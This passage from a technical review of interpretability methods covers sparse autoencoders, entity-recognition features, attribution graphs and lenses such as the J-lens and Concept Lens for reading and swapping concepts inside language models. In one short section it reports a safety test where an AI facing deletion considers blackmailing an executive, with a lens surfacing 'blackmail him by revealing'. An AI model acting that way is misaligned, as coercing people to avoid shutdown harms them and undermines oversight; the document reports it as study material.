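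The answers are compatible, because a neuron can have a readable output even if nobody can explain how the earlier layers determine when it fires. The baseball neuron, for example, has a clear effect, but its input depends on calculations that the researchers couldn't explain. The studies also used different models. Pythia's neurons have no gates, so some of the disagreement may come from the models rather than the methods. Running the athlete task on Llama or Qwen with the newer tools would help separate these two causes.

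The 2026 results show that researchers can once again describe individual neurons, but not that each name has its own neuron. The John neuron isn't specific to one name, because it contributes equally for John the Ripper, the password tool, and for the evangelist. It is also in layer 28 of 32, close to where the model chooses its next token, so it probably helps produce the word "John", which is only the beginning of the name "John the Ripper".

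If the model represents the password tool as a distinct thing, something other than the shared neuron must distinguish it from the evangelist. Other neurons might add "password" in one case and "Bible" in the other, and together with the shared neuron they would identify the right John. This resembles the four-neuron example, except that each part of the pattern would have its own meaning.

A combination like this would form in the residual stream, which may be more crowded than the MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, a list of readable neurons could explain what the model adds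 at each step without showing how the finished activation represents one particular John.

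## Sparse autoencoder features for people, places and terms

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features that researchers can examine separately. If superposition lets a model represent more concepts than it has dimensions, a dictionary with many more entries than dimensions might have a separate entry for each concept. For "John the Ripper", researchers would hope to find a feature for the password tool, or at least a readable combination of features such as "John" and "password cracking".

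### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on saved activations, usually from one layer, while leaving the language model unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Their SAE first calculates how strongly each feature fires, then uses these strengths to rebuild the activation:

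strength of feature i = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

reconstruction = c + Σ (strength of feature i × dᵢ)

Here x is the activation, wᵢ and bᵢ determine when the feature fires, dᵢ is the direction it adds, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of them except x to minimise

|x − reconstruction|² + λ Σ (strength of feature i × |dᵢ|)

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises active features in proportion to their strength, so most strengths end up at zero. λ sets the balance between them. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the strongest features, for example an average of 128 per activation.

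Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features fired at each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% of it may be missing from the features. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

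Features come out of training without labels, so researchers work out what each one means from the texts that activate it most strongly. With large dictionaries, they usually use a language model for this. For example, *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to describe 36,864 features of a small model from the 16 strongest contexts for each. These descriptions may not fit a feature's weaker activations, because the labelling model is given only the strongest ones.

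To test whether a feature affects the model's behaviour, researchers turn it up or down, which they call steering:

new activation = old activation + α × d

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. If the feature's label is right, the output should change accordingly. Steering with a large α can disrupt the model whichever direction is used, so a good experiment also steers with unrelated directions at the same strength.

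### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature comes from the 34-million-feature dictionary. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in passages that include travel advice, dialogue and a comparison with another bridge. It activates more weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 texts that activated the feature, and it rated the strong activations as highly consistent with the label.

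*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Both descriptions can be true if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. A strong activation is then good evidence that the text mentions the bridge, while a weak one suggests only a related subject. Whether the feature is specific to one name depends on the activation threshold, as with the neurons that respond to Titanic and Trump.

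The Golden Gate Bridge feature does well on the test of stability across wordings. According to Anthropic, it fires on discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek as well as English. It also fires on pictures of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained the SAE only on text. A detector for the English words "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge" could not do this, so the feature must respond to something closer to the bridge itself.

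The published examples don't show exactly where in the name this representation forms. Anthropic displayed the text with a simplified tokenizer, so a reader can't tell whether the feature fires only on the last real token or already at "Gate", where few other continuations are likely.

Anthropic reports that when its researchers amplified the feature, Claude's replies began to focus on the bridge. *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* reports that with enough amplification, Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every reply and answered as if it were the physical bridge. Amplifying the feature therefore has a specific effect on the output, but the strength is unusual, and the model may not depend on the feature to answer an ordinary question about the bridge. A closer test of how the model uses the feature would be to replace it with one for another landmark and check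 whether answers about location and height change to match.

### Features for known and unknown names

Some features indicate whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for these features in Google's Gemma 2 models, using names of basketball players, films, songs and cities. They asked the model for facts about each, such as a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Lucky guesses could put some names in the wrong group.

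They then recorded which SAE features fired at the last token of each name and scored every feature:

separation score = share of known names where it fires − share of unknown names where it fires

A feature that fired on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones, for example, would score 0.85. They calculated a second score, for unknown names, by reversing the subtraction. To find features that work for every kind of name, they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories. They also excluded features that fired on more than 2% of random tokens.

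The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 in the 2-billion-parameter model and then levelled off. These are some of the names on which the two top features fired:

| Known-name feature | Unknown-name feature |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |
| San Francisco | Anthon |

The film and song titles are especially informative because the two titles in each pair end in the same words. The token "Men" appears in both the real and the invented film title, so its activation must contain information about the earlier number. "Turquoise" and "Submarine" are both ordinary words, so the model must also be responding to the combination. However, the features indicate only that the name is familiar, not which film or song it is. Similarly, the early MLPs in the Google DeepMind study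 produced larger outputs for real athletes than for invented combinations of names.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the unknown-name features fired more often on these titles and the known-name features fired less often.

The researchers found the features in the base model, before the training that turns it into a chatbot, but used them to steer the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown names, turning up the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost every time. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. When they changed the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply.

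The effects also appeared in individual answers. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer when the researchers turned up the known-name feature. When they turned up the unknown-name feature, the model refused to answer a question about a famous player. For comparison, the researchers also steered with random features at the same strength. Their changes were large, about twice the length of the activation they altered. The results were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama-3.1-8B.

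Part of the effect comes from attention. In Gemma, as in older models, attention heads in later layers extract facts from the last token of a name, and they attend more to known names. Turning up the unknown-name feature at the last token reduced this attention even for famous names, and turning up the known-name feature increased it.

### From a name to an answer

To see how features work together, researchers can build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku:

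1. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features. It resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what the MLPs add instead of rewriting a finished activation.
2. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention weights and added correction terms wherever the replacement's activations differed from the original's.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, and removed the weak links.
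4. They grouped features with related meanings by hand.
5. They turned groups of features up or down in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original model in a different way. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are among these successes.

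One case contrasts Michael Jordan with an unknown person called Michael Batkin. Claude completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. In the graph for the apology, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group.

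The name "Michael Jordan" activates a group of features related to him, which activate features for known people and known answers. Those known-person and known-answer features suppress the "can't answer" group, and Claude says "Basketball". When the researchers turned up the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they turned those features down in the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

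These results agree with those of Ferrando and colleagues, but the graph doesn't fully match the model. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

A model can also recognise a name but lack the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers turned them down far enough, Claude declined to answer. Claude seems to have answered originally because it recognised Karpathy's name.

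Another graph includes features for a place that the prompt never names. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also uses a direct route from Dallas to "Austin" alongside this two-step one.

Lindsey and colleagues tested each step in the original model. Turning down the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led Claude to name other state capitals. Turning down the "capital" features left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

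This shows that the model uses these features in later computation, which the Golden Gate Bridge experiment left open. The replacement changed only the state, and the model gave the new state's capital. Features for places that aren't US states also worked but sometimes needed more amplification, possibly because they fit less naturally into this calculation. The next section covers similar replacements that don't require a dictionary of features.

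In a medical example, the prompt describes a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asks which other symptom to check. Claude suggests visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The word "preeclampsia", which tokenizers probably split, isn't in the prompt, but some of the active features normally fire most strongly on that word. When the researchers turned down the preeclampsia features, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem.

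The model can therefore use a representation of the condition without reading any token of its name. But the researchers grouped the "preeclampsia features" together themselves. Some of these features respond to the word, some to symptoms and others to any discussion of the condition. The same is true of the Texas and Michael Jordan groups, so these experiments don't show that each concept has a single feature.

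### Whether features are the model's own units

SAE features change with the size of the dictionary. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, an effect that researchers call feature splitting. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues describe a feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary that fires on popular attractions, including the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. Their feature for the bridge alone comes from the 34-million-feature dictionary. The model's own units presumably don't depend on the dictionary researchers use, so we can't tell from the dictionaries alone whether the model treats the bridge as a unit or as one attraction among many.

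Patrick Leask and colleagues examined this problem in 2025 by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes. Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others were close substitutes for features it already had. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, which broke many of them into simpler parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAEs don't find a complete list of basic units.

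The penalty on active features can also distort which features fire. In an invented example, suppose the activation at "Paris" is the sum of a "city" direction and a "Paris" direction, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the other. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

| Features used | Strengths | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) |
|---|---|---|
| "City" and "Paris" separately | 1 and 1 | 2 |
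| One combined feature for both | √2 | 1.41 |

A sparse autoencoder can represent "Paris" with two features, one for Paris and one for cities, or with a single feature that combines them. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined feature is sparser. Training therefore tends to produce a "Paris" feature that includes being a city, while the general "city" feature fires on other cities but not on "Paris", an effect called absorption. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give the example of a feature for the word "short" that fires in place of a broader feature for words starting with "s".

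Absorption can keep the "city" feature from firing at "Paris" even when the model represents Paris as a city. It can also lead the SAE to learn a single Paris feature that combines properties the model keeps separate, because those properties always occur together in the training text. A single feature for a famous name is therefore weaker evidence of a single unit in the model than it appears.

Interventions on separate properties can help distinguish these possibilities. RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a method can change one property of an entity without affecting the others. For example, changing Paris's continent to Asia should change the model's answer about the city's continent but not about its language. The best method learned directions spread across the activation from examples of the properties to change and preserve. SAE features,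 which are learned without such examples, separated the properties less well.

If researchers can change one property and leave the rest, the activation at the end of a name consists at least partly of separable attributes. The name can still function as a unit in other respects. For example, the model can assemble "Paris" at one position, and later attention heads can still read its country and language separately. Separable attributes also fit the experiment on capitals in the section on probing, where Merin changed the country at the last token of a city's name and the model's answer changed to match.

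### Features that depend on a few tokens

A feature can also have a convincing label but respond mainly to particular words. Ma and colleagues tested features that seem to represent reasoning. In each of 14 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features whose activation differed most between written-out reasoning and ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 30–78% of these features got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens.

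The researchers then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text. This made 45–90% of the features activate more strongly, though only slightly for some. For 248 of the rest, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to find ordinary text that activated the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't. It succeeded often enough that none of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, and the study doesn't rule out that a model represents reasoning across many features together.

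Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the penalty shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ/2 is 0.5 and the word "wait" contributes a component of 3, while the reasoning has the same total length but is spread over 100 directions, with typical components of about 0.3. The SAE then keeps 2.5 of the component for "wait" but loses most of the reasoning, because it sets about nine in ten of the reasoning components to zero.

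For names, depending on a few tokens is less of a problem. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge should fire on "Golden Gate Bridge", and within English text those tokens could account for most of its activation. Researchers still need to know whether the feature depends on the whole name or on one part of it. They could apply the same tests, inserting "Gate" or "Bridge" into unrelated text and describing the landmark without naming it. The features that separate "12 Angry Men" from "20 Angry Men" would pass at least the first test, and the bridge feature's response to pictures suggests that it would also respond to a description.

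But the calculation does suggest how features could misrepresent names. If a model represents a person with one strong, stable component that identifies them and many weak components that encode facts about them, an SAE may keep the first and discard many of the others. The resulting feature would look like a simple label for the name, even though the model's representation also included those facts.

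### Training on neighbouring tokens and longer passages

An ordinary SAE treats every token's activation as a separate example, so its training doesn't account for which tokens belong together. Several new versions use information from more than one position, mainly to find features that depend less on individual words.

Temporal SAEs, which Usha Bhalla and colleagues introduced in 2025, reserve some features for information that lasts across tokens. Training rewards these features for having similar strengths at neighbouring positions, while the others can represent details of individual tokens. In principle, this could produce a feature that covers a whole phrase, but it could also work against features for names. For example, a feature for black holes should often be inactive at "black", since the next word could be "coffee", and activate only at "hole". Rewarding similar strengths at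 both positions discourages this pattern.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on longer stretches of text. They divided documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and averaged the activations in each chunk. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's average, while their Cross-Chunk SAE uses it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so the Cross-Chunk SAE has to rely on what they have in common.

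They compared these with an ordinary SAE and a temporal one, all with 65,536 features and trained on the same billion tokens from the model Qwen3.5-9B:

- **Finding related passages.** Given one passage, they used the features to look for another from the same document with few words in common. The right passage was among the top five results 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with the temporal SAE, which did better than the ordinary one.
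- **Detecting a change of plan.** They rewrote passages in which someone abandons one approach for another, removing cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk recognised 66% of them. The ordinary and temporal SAEs both recognised less than 5%, although the temporal SAE had the best overall score on the original reasoning passages.
- **General concepts.** In a random sample, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features represented a consistent high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for the ordinary SAE.

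These are improvements for broad subjects and patterns of reasoning, but the tests don't measure how well the SAEs find names. The count of general concepts excludes features that a fixed phrase can explain, so a perfect detector for the words "black hole" wouldn't be counted. The chunks are also much longer than a name, so if the model completes its representation of "Neil Young" at "Young", that position contributes at most one thirty-second of the average.

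Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged over whole messages instead of chunks of a set length. They trained an SAE on the mean activation of each message in conversations with a chatbot. In their test data, a chatbot's message has about 170 tokens on average. They compared the result with an ordinary SAE trained on the same conversations, with 32,768 features in each:

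| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Turn-averaged SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How often its features gave the fuller description of a message | 67.0% | 87.9% |
| How often a judge could match its features to the right message out of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Error in reconstructing a message's average activation | 0.355 | 0.097 |
| Error in reconstructing a single token's activation | 0.162 | 1.799 |

For the first two rows, the researchers listed the ordinary SAE's features by their highest activation anywhere in the message, and a language model did the judging. The first row shows the average win rate against four other sets of features.

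The turn-averaged features described a message's subject, style and tone more completely, but they were worse at telling it apart from other messages. Der and colleagues explain that averaging removes the rare details that make a text distinctive. Names are often details of this kind. The turn-averaged SAE's error of 1.799, in the last row of the table, is an even bigger problem for studying names. An SAE that always output zero would have an error of 1, so the turn-averaged SAE can't usefully describe the activation at "Young".

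Der and colleagues avoided this failure by training one SAE on both tasks. All of its features together reconstructed each token, and half of them also had to reconstruct the message's average. Its errors were 0.116 for averages and 0.167 for single tokens, each close to the better figure in the table. It therefore keeps the detail that names require, but its training includes no information about where a name begins or ends.

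Training on longer stretches of text has so far helped SAEs find broader topics, but there is no comparable evidence that it helps them find names and phrases. Der and colleagues mention the earlier finding that information about a name gathers at its last token, but leave open how averaging interacts with this. An SAE might handle names better if its training gave extra weight to the last tokens of names and set phrases. Researchers could test whether such an SAE separates "black hole" from "black coffee" better than an ordinary SAE of the same size.

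## Reading and swapping concepts the model has not written

The Dallas example in the previous section is a multi-hop question, meaning its answer depends on an intermediate fact the text never states. Questions like this are a demanding test of how models represent names. If researchers find "John Lennon" in the activations for a prompt that doesn't mention him, attention can't have copied the two words from earlier in the text. Researchers can also replace the model's representation of Lennon with that of another musician and check whether the answer changes to match.

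### Finding the intermediate step

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer "Yoko Ono", a model would normally have to work out that the performer is John Lennon. They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each model, they discarded questions it could answer with one clue missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is".

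They then used Patchscopes to put activations into words in six Llama and Pythia models. On questions the models got right, the activation at the end of "Imagine" yielded the intermediate name 46–75% of the time, depending on the model. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the name first appeared around layer 8 on average. The final answer first appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17.

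This order could explain why models fail on some questions even when they have both facts stored. By the time a model has identified Lennon, it may have passed the layers that could supply his wife's name. To test this, Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones at the same position, so that the layers in between processed them again. For 32–66% of the wrong answers, at least one pair of layers produced the right one. There were hundreds of possible pairs, and the experiment doesn't show how to pick a working one in advance.

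A Patchscope can also output a person's name when the activation only weakly suggests that person. Copying a whole activation can't show that the answer depended on Lennon in particular. To show that, researchers need to change one concept and leave everything else unchanged.

### The logit lens and the J-lens

The simplest way to list the concepts in an activation is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It multiplies an activation from any layer by the unembedding, as Geva and colleagues did to calculate their attributes rate. This treats the activation as if it were in the final layer's format, which works reasonably well in late layers and badly in early ones.

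Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic correct for the change in format in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, uses a matrix of sensitivities called a Jacobian. Each entry gives how much one number in a later activation changes when one number in an earlier activation changes slightly. For each layer, they average these matrices:

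J = average of ∂(final-layer activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at this layer, position t)

token scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here h is the activation, W is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding. The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts, every position t in them and every position t′ from t onwards. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, gives the logit lens.

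In any one text, an activation may lead to a particular word for reasons specific to that text. Averaging keeps the part of the effect that holds across texts, so the scores reflect what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The highest-scoring tokens can therefore include words the model never writes. For example, given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers.

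The tuned lens, an older alternative, also uses one matrix per layer but trains it to match the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer early, so it's less useful for finding intermediate steps.

Later mathematical work has examined which concepts the J-lens favours. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that it favours what they call coherent features, which are roughly directions in which a small change grows consistently as it passes through the model. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse its output as predictions of a few concepts that the model may express soon. On both accounts, the J-lens gives a selective view of an activation, so a concept missing from its list may still be present.

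### Swapping one concept for another

Multiplying W by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. To swap "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone:

c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(c′ − c)

The columns of V are the two directions, its pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the two amounts c, and c′ is c with its entries swapped. For example, a hypothetical activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". The researchers made this swap at every position across a band of middle layers, and the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6.

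They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing the replacement at random from the same category. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

A swap could succeed for the wrong reason if the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6". To check, the researchers compared swapping the concepts with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the model, as expected if the model identifies the animal before retrieving the number of legs.

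A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. When the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in response to the matching prompts. Across countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 such swaps made the correct answer for the new concept the model's top answer, and 101 did so at double strength. At normal strength, the swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries and in none for number words. Most failures involved concepts whose directions were only weakly present before the swap.

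J-lens directions account for a small part of a concept's representation but much of its effect on these answers. The researchers built a representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. They split each representation into a combination of at most 25 J-lens directions, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the concept's J-lens directions in later layers.

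### Why "blackmail" appears as "black"

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't name a concept whose name takes several tokens. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, an AI system that is about to be wiped discovers an executive's affair. At a point where the model is considering blackmail, the J-lens lists "black" and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". On a question that depends on photosynthesis, the closest it gets is "phot".

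Researchers would have to generate a word's first token before they could measure how each activation affects the probability of the whole word. For example, the probability of "mail" as the second token of "blackmail" depends on the model having already written "black". Averaging the J-lens scores of a word's tokens didn't help.

The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as a proof of concept, instead gives every word on a list its own direction:

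1. They made a list of about 12,700 common words.
2. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to it naturally but stop just before it.
3. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the final position.
4. They subtracted the average for the other words and adjusted for how much activations vary in each direction.

For a word w, this gives the template:

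t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the word's mean activation, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance, which measures how the entries of the activations vary together. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable. Suppose a word's mean differs from the overall mean by (2, 1), and the two entries vary independently with variances of 4 and 1. Ignoring λ, the template is (0.5, 1). The first entry differs more from the overall mean, but it also varies more from passage to passage, so its value in the template is smaller.

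The formula is related to the J-lens through a result called Stein's lemma. If activations x follow a normal distribution, then for a smooth function g:

average gradient of g = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

Let g(x) be the probability that the model outputs w next. The left side is then roughly what the J-lens measures for a single token. On the right, g(x) gives more weight to activations that make w likely, so the average is proportional to μ_w − μ, and the whole right side is proportional to the template without λ. The match is only approximate because real activations don't follow a normal distribution and the next word depends on more than one activation.

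### Tests by number of tokens

The researchers tested both lenses on 126 multi-hop questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. A reading succeeded if the concept appeared among the top ten. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success rate fell sharply as concepts got longer. The template lens's success rate stayed about the same at every length. The researchers found the same pattern when they swapped concepts in 112 pairs, 53 with single tokens and 59 with several.

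In one test, the model had to give the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. Replacing the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names, produced neither change. The model's answer therefore depends on something that the full-name template captures but the first-token direction doesn't.

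However, passages that lead up to "Tchaikovsky" are likely to mention Russia or ballet, so the template may include nationality as well as the composer's identity. The timing test that addressed this concern for "spider" and "ant" used J-lens directions. Asking about Beethoven's instrument or city of birth after the same swap would show whether the template includes more than his nationality.

This concern is more serious because, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer in early layers instead of the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues report other faults. In the final layers, the word the model is about to write appears in the top ten only 67% of the time. A few words rank highly in many unrelated texts, and the researchers simply removed them from the list. The list has to be fixed in advance, and each new word requires a few hundred runs of the model.

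### Free-form phrases from the oracle lens

The same researchers developed the oracle lens for phrases that nobody has listed. They first train a reconstructor, a model that converts any phrase into a template-like direction. They then train a second model, the oracle, to suggest phrases for a given activation. The oracle's reward is higher when a nonnegative weighted sum of the phrases' directions is closer to the original activation.

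In Claude Haiku 4.5, the phrases recovered on average only 31% of the activation's variance, after a rescaling that gives every direction equal variance. But in the safety test, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" at the sign-off of an email, where nothing in the nearby wording suggested it. For faulty code, it named the error message the code would cause.

At most positions, the phrases look like predictions of the next few words. At full stops and line breaks, they are more often comments on the situation. Training rewarded only reconstruction, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the activations themselves.

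### Concept Lens

Gong and colleagues wanted to read longer concepts without a fixed list or extra trained models. Their method, Concept Lens, lets the model suggest the concepts and then scores them separately:

1. **Propose.** They take possible first tokens from the top 100 on the J-lens list, such as "black". They give the model the original prompt and one of these tokens, and ask it to complete the concept it would be thinking of. They keep up to 25 candidates per layer, each at most four tokens long.
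2. **Represent.** They put each candidate into a fixed text that asks the model to remember it and then states that the capital of France is Paris. They collect activations from that unrelated statement.
3. **Score.** They compare the candidate's representation with the original activation and rank it against the other candidates and the whole vocabulary.

The representation is a weighted average over positions in the unrelated statement:

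v = Σ αₜ(hₜ − μₜ)

Here hₜ is the activation at position t when the text contains the candidate, μₜ is the average activation at that position for other concepts, and αₜ is a fixed weight. The score equals the cosine similarity between norm(Jv) and norm(Jh), up to a constant. If v and h come from different layers, the researchers first convert v so that its effect on the final layer stays about the same.

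To check whether v represents the whole concept, they took 500 words that are single tokens in all five of their models and split each in two, as in air + port. For each split word, they looked for the closest match to v among the J-lens directions of the 500 intact words. The match was correct for 98.0–99.8% of words, depending on the model. Replacing v with the direction of the first piece gave 29.0–58.2%, and replacing it with the average of the two pieces' directions gave 23.4–66.8%.

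This result supports the patching experiments on split words, using a different method. It also shows that later positions hold enough information to identify the word, even in a sentence about something else. But every word in the test has a single-token form, so the result doesn't show that the model represents a phrase like "black hole" equally well.

### The results on 2,400 questions

For longer concepts, Gong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 1,200 pairs of incomplete sentences. One sentence stops just before naming the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. Its intermediate concept is "black hole" and its answer is "event horizon". All the intermediate concepts are two to four tokens long, and 63% have more than one word.

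The table shows how often the right concept reached the top ten. Some runs used the R-lens, which Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda introduced in August 2026 as a variant of the J-lens. The R-lens changes how the sensitivities pass back through parts of the model, which makes early layers easier to read. The public file collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* contains matching J-lens and R-lens pairs for eight models.

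| Model | Concept Lens with J-lens | Concept Lens with R-lens | Template lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% |
| Average | 36.6% | 54.5% | 21.7% |

A concept counted if it reached the top ten at any of 26–52 middle layers, so the table doesn't show how often a concept can be read from a single activation. In a test at a single layer of Qwen3.6-27B, Concept Lens found the concept for only 1.1% of questions with J-lens and 2.8% with R-lens. A public version of the oracle lens, which covers only that layer, mentioned it for 2.2%. The layer comes just before the ones where the J-lens works best.

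The template lens does worse here than in Anthropic's tests mainly because its list of concepts usually lacks the right one. Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 concepts, three times as many as in the version they adapted, but the list included the right concept for only 25.7% of the questions. When the list did include the right concept, the lens ranked it in the top ten 77–91% of the time. Anthropic's comparison by length tested how well templates represent long words, while this one also tests whether a list made in advance contains the right words.

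When the researchers added the right concept to every list, the template lens reached 67.5–80.8%, compared with 80.2–98.8% for Concept Lens with J-lens. Concept Lens still did better, but the gap was much smaller for some models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the template lens reached 80.8% and Concept Lens reached 83.3%.

### Swaps with longer concepts

Each pair of sentences asks for the same property of two different concepts, so the researchers could replace one concept with the other and predict the new answer. They called a swap clean if the new answer entered the model's top ten and the original one dropped out:

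| Change to the activations | Clean swaps |
|---|---|
| Remove the original concept and add the other | 15.7–59.4% |
| Only add the other concept | 6.8–54.9% |
| Only remove the original concept | 0.9–1.7% |
| Only add a random direction at the same strength | 0.8–1.6% |
| Remove and add, using template lens directions | 1.4–9.8% |

The first three rows use Concept Lens directions. The random directions are most fairly compared with the second row, because in both cases the researchers added a direction without removing the original concept. The concept's own direction still did far better. The success rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic counted a success only when the new answer was the model's top choice.

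Missing entries in the template list can't fully explain the last row, since a swap requires a direction for each concept. The template edits may have been too weak, as the original answer stayed in the top ten in 41–92% of trials, compared with 4–32% for Concept Lens. The researchers set the strength of each edit by how much of a direction was present in the other sentence's activations. That amount could be small for templates, which favour directions in which activations vary little. Anthropic also changed every position in the prompt and used different models.

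### Could the prompt give the concept away?

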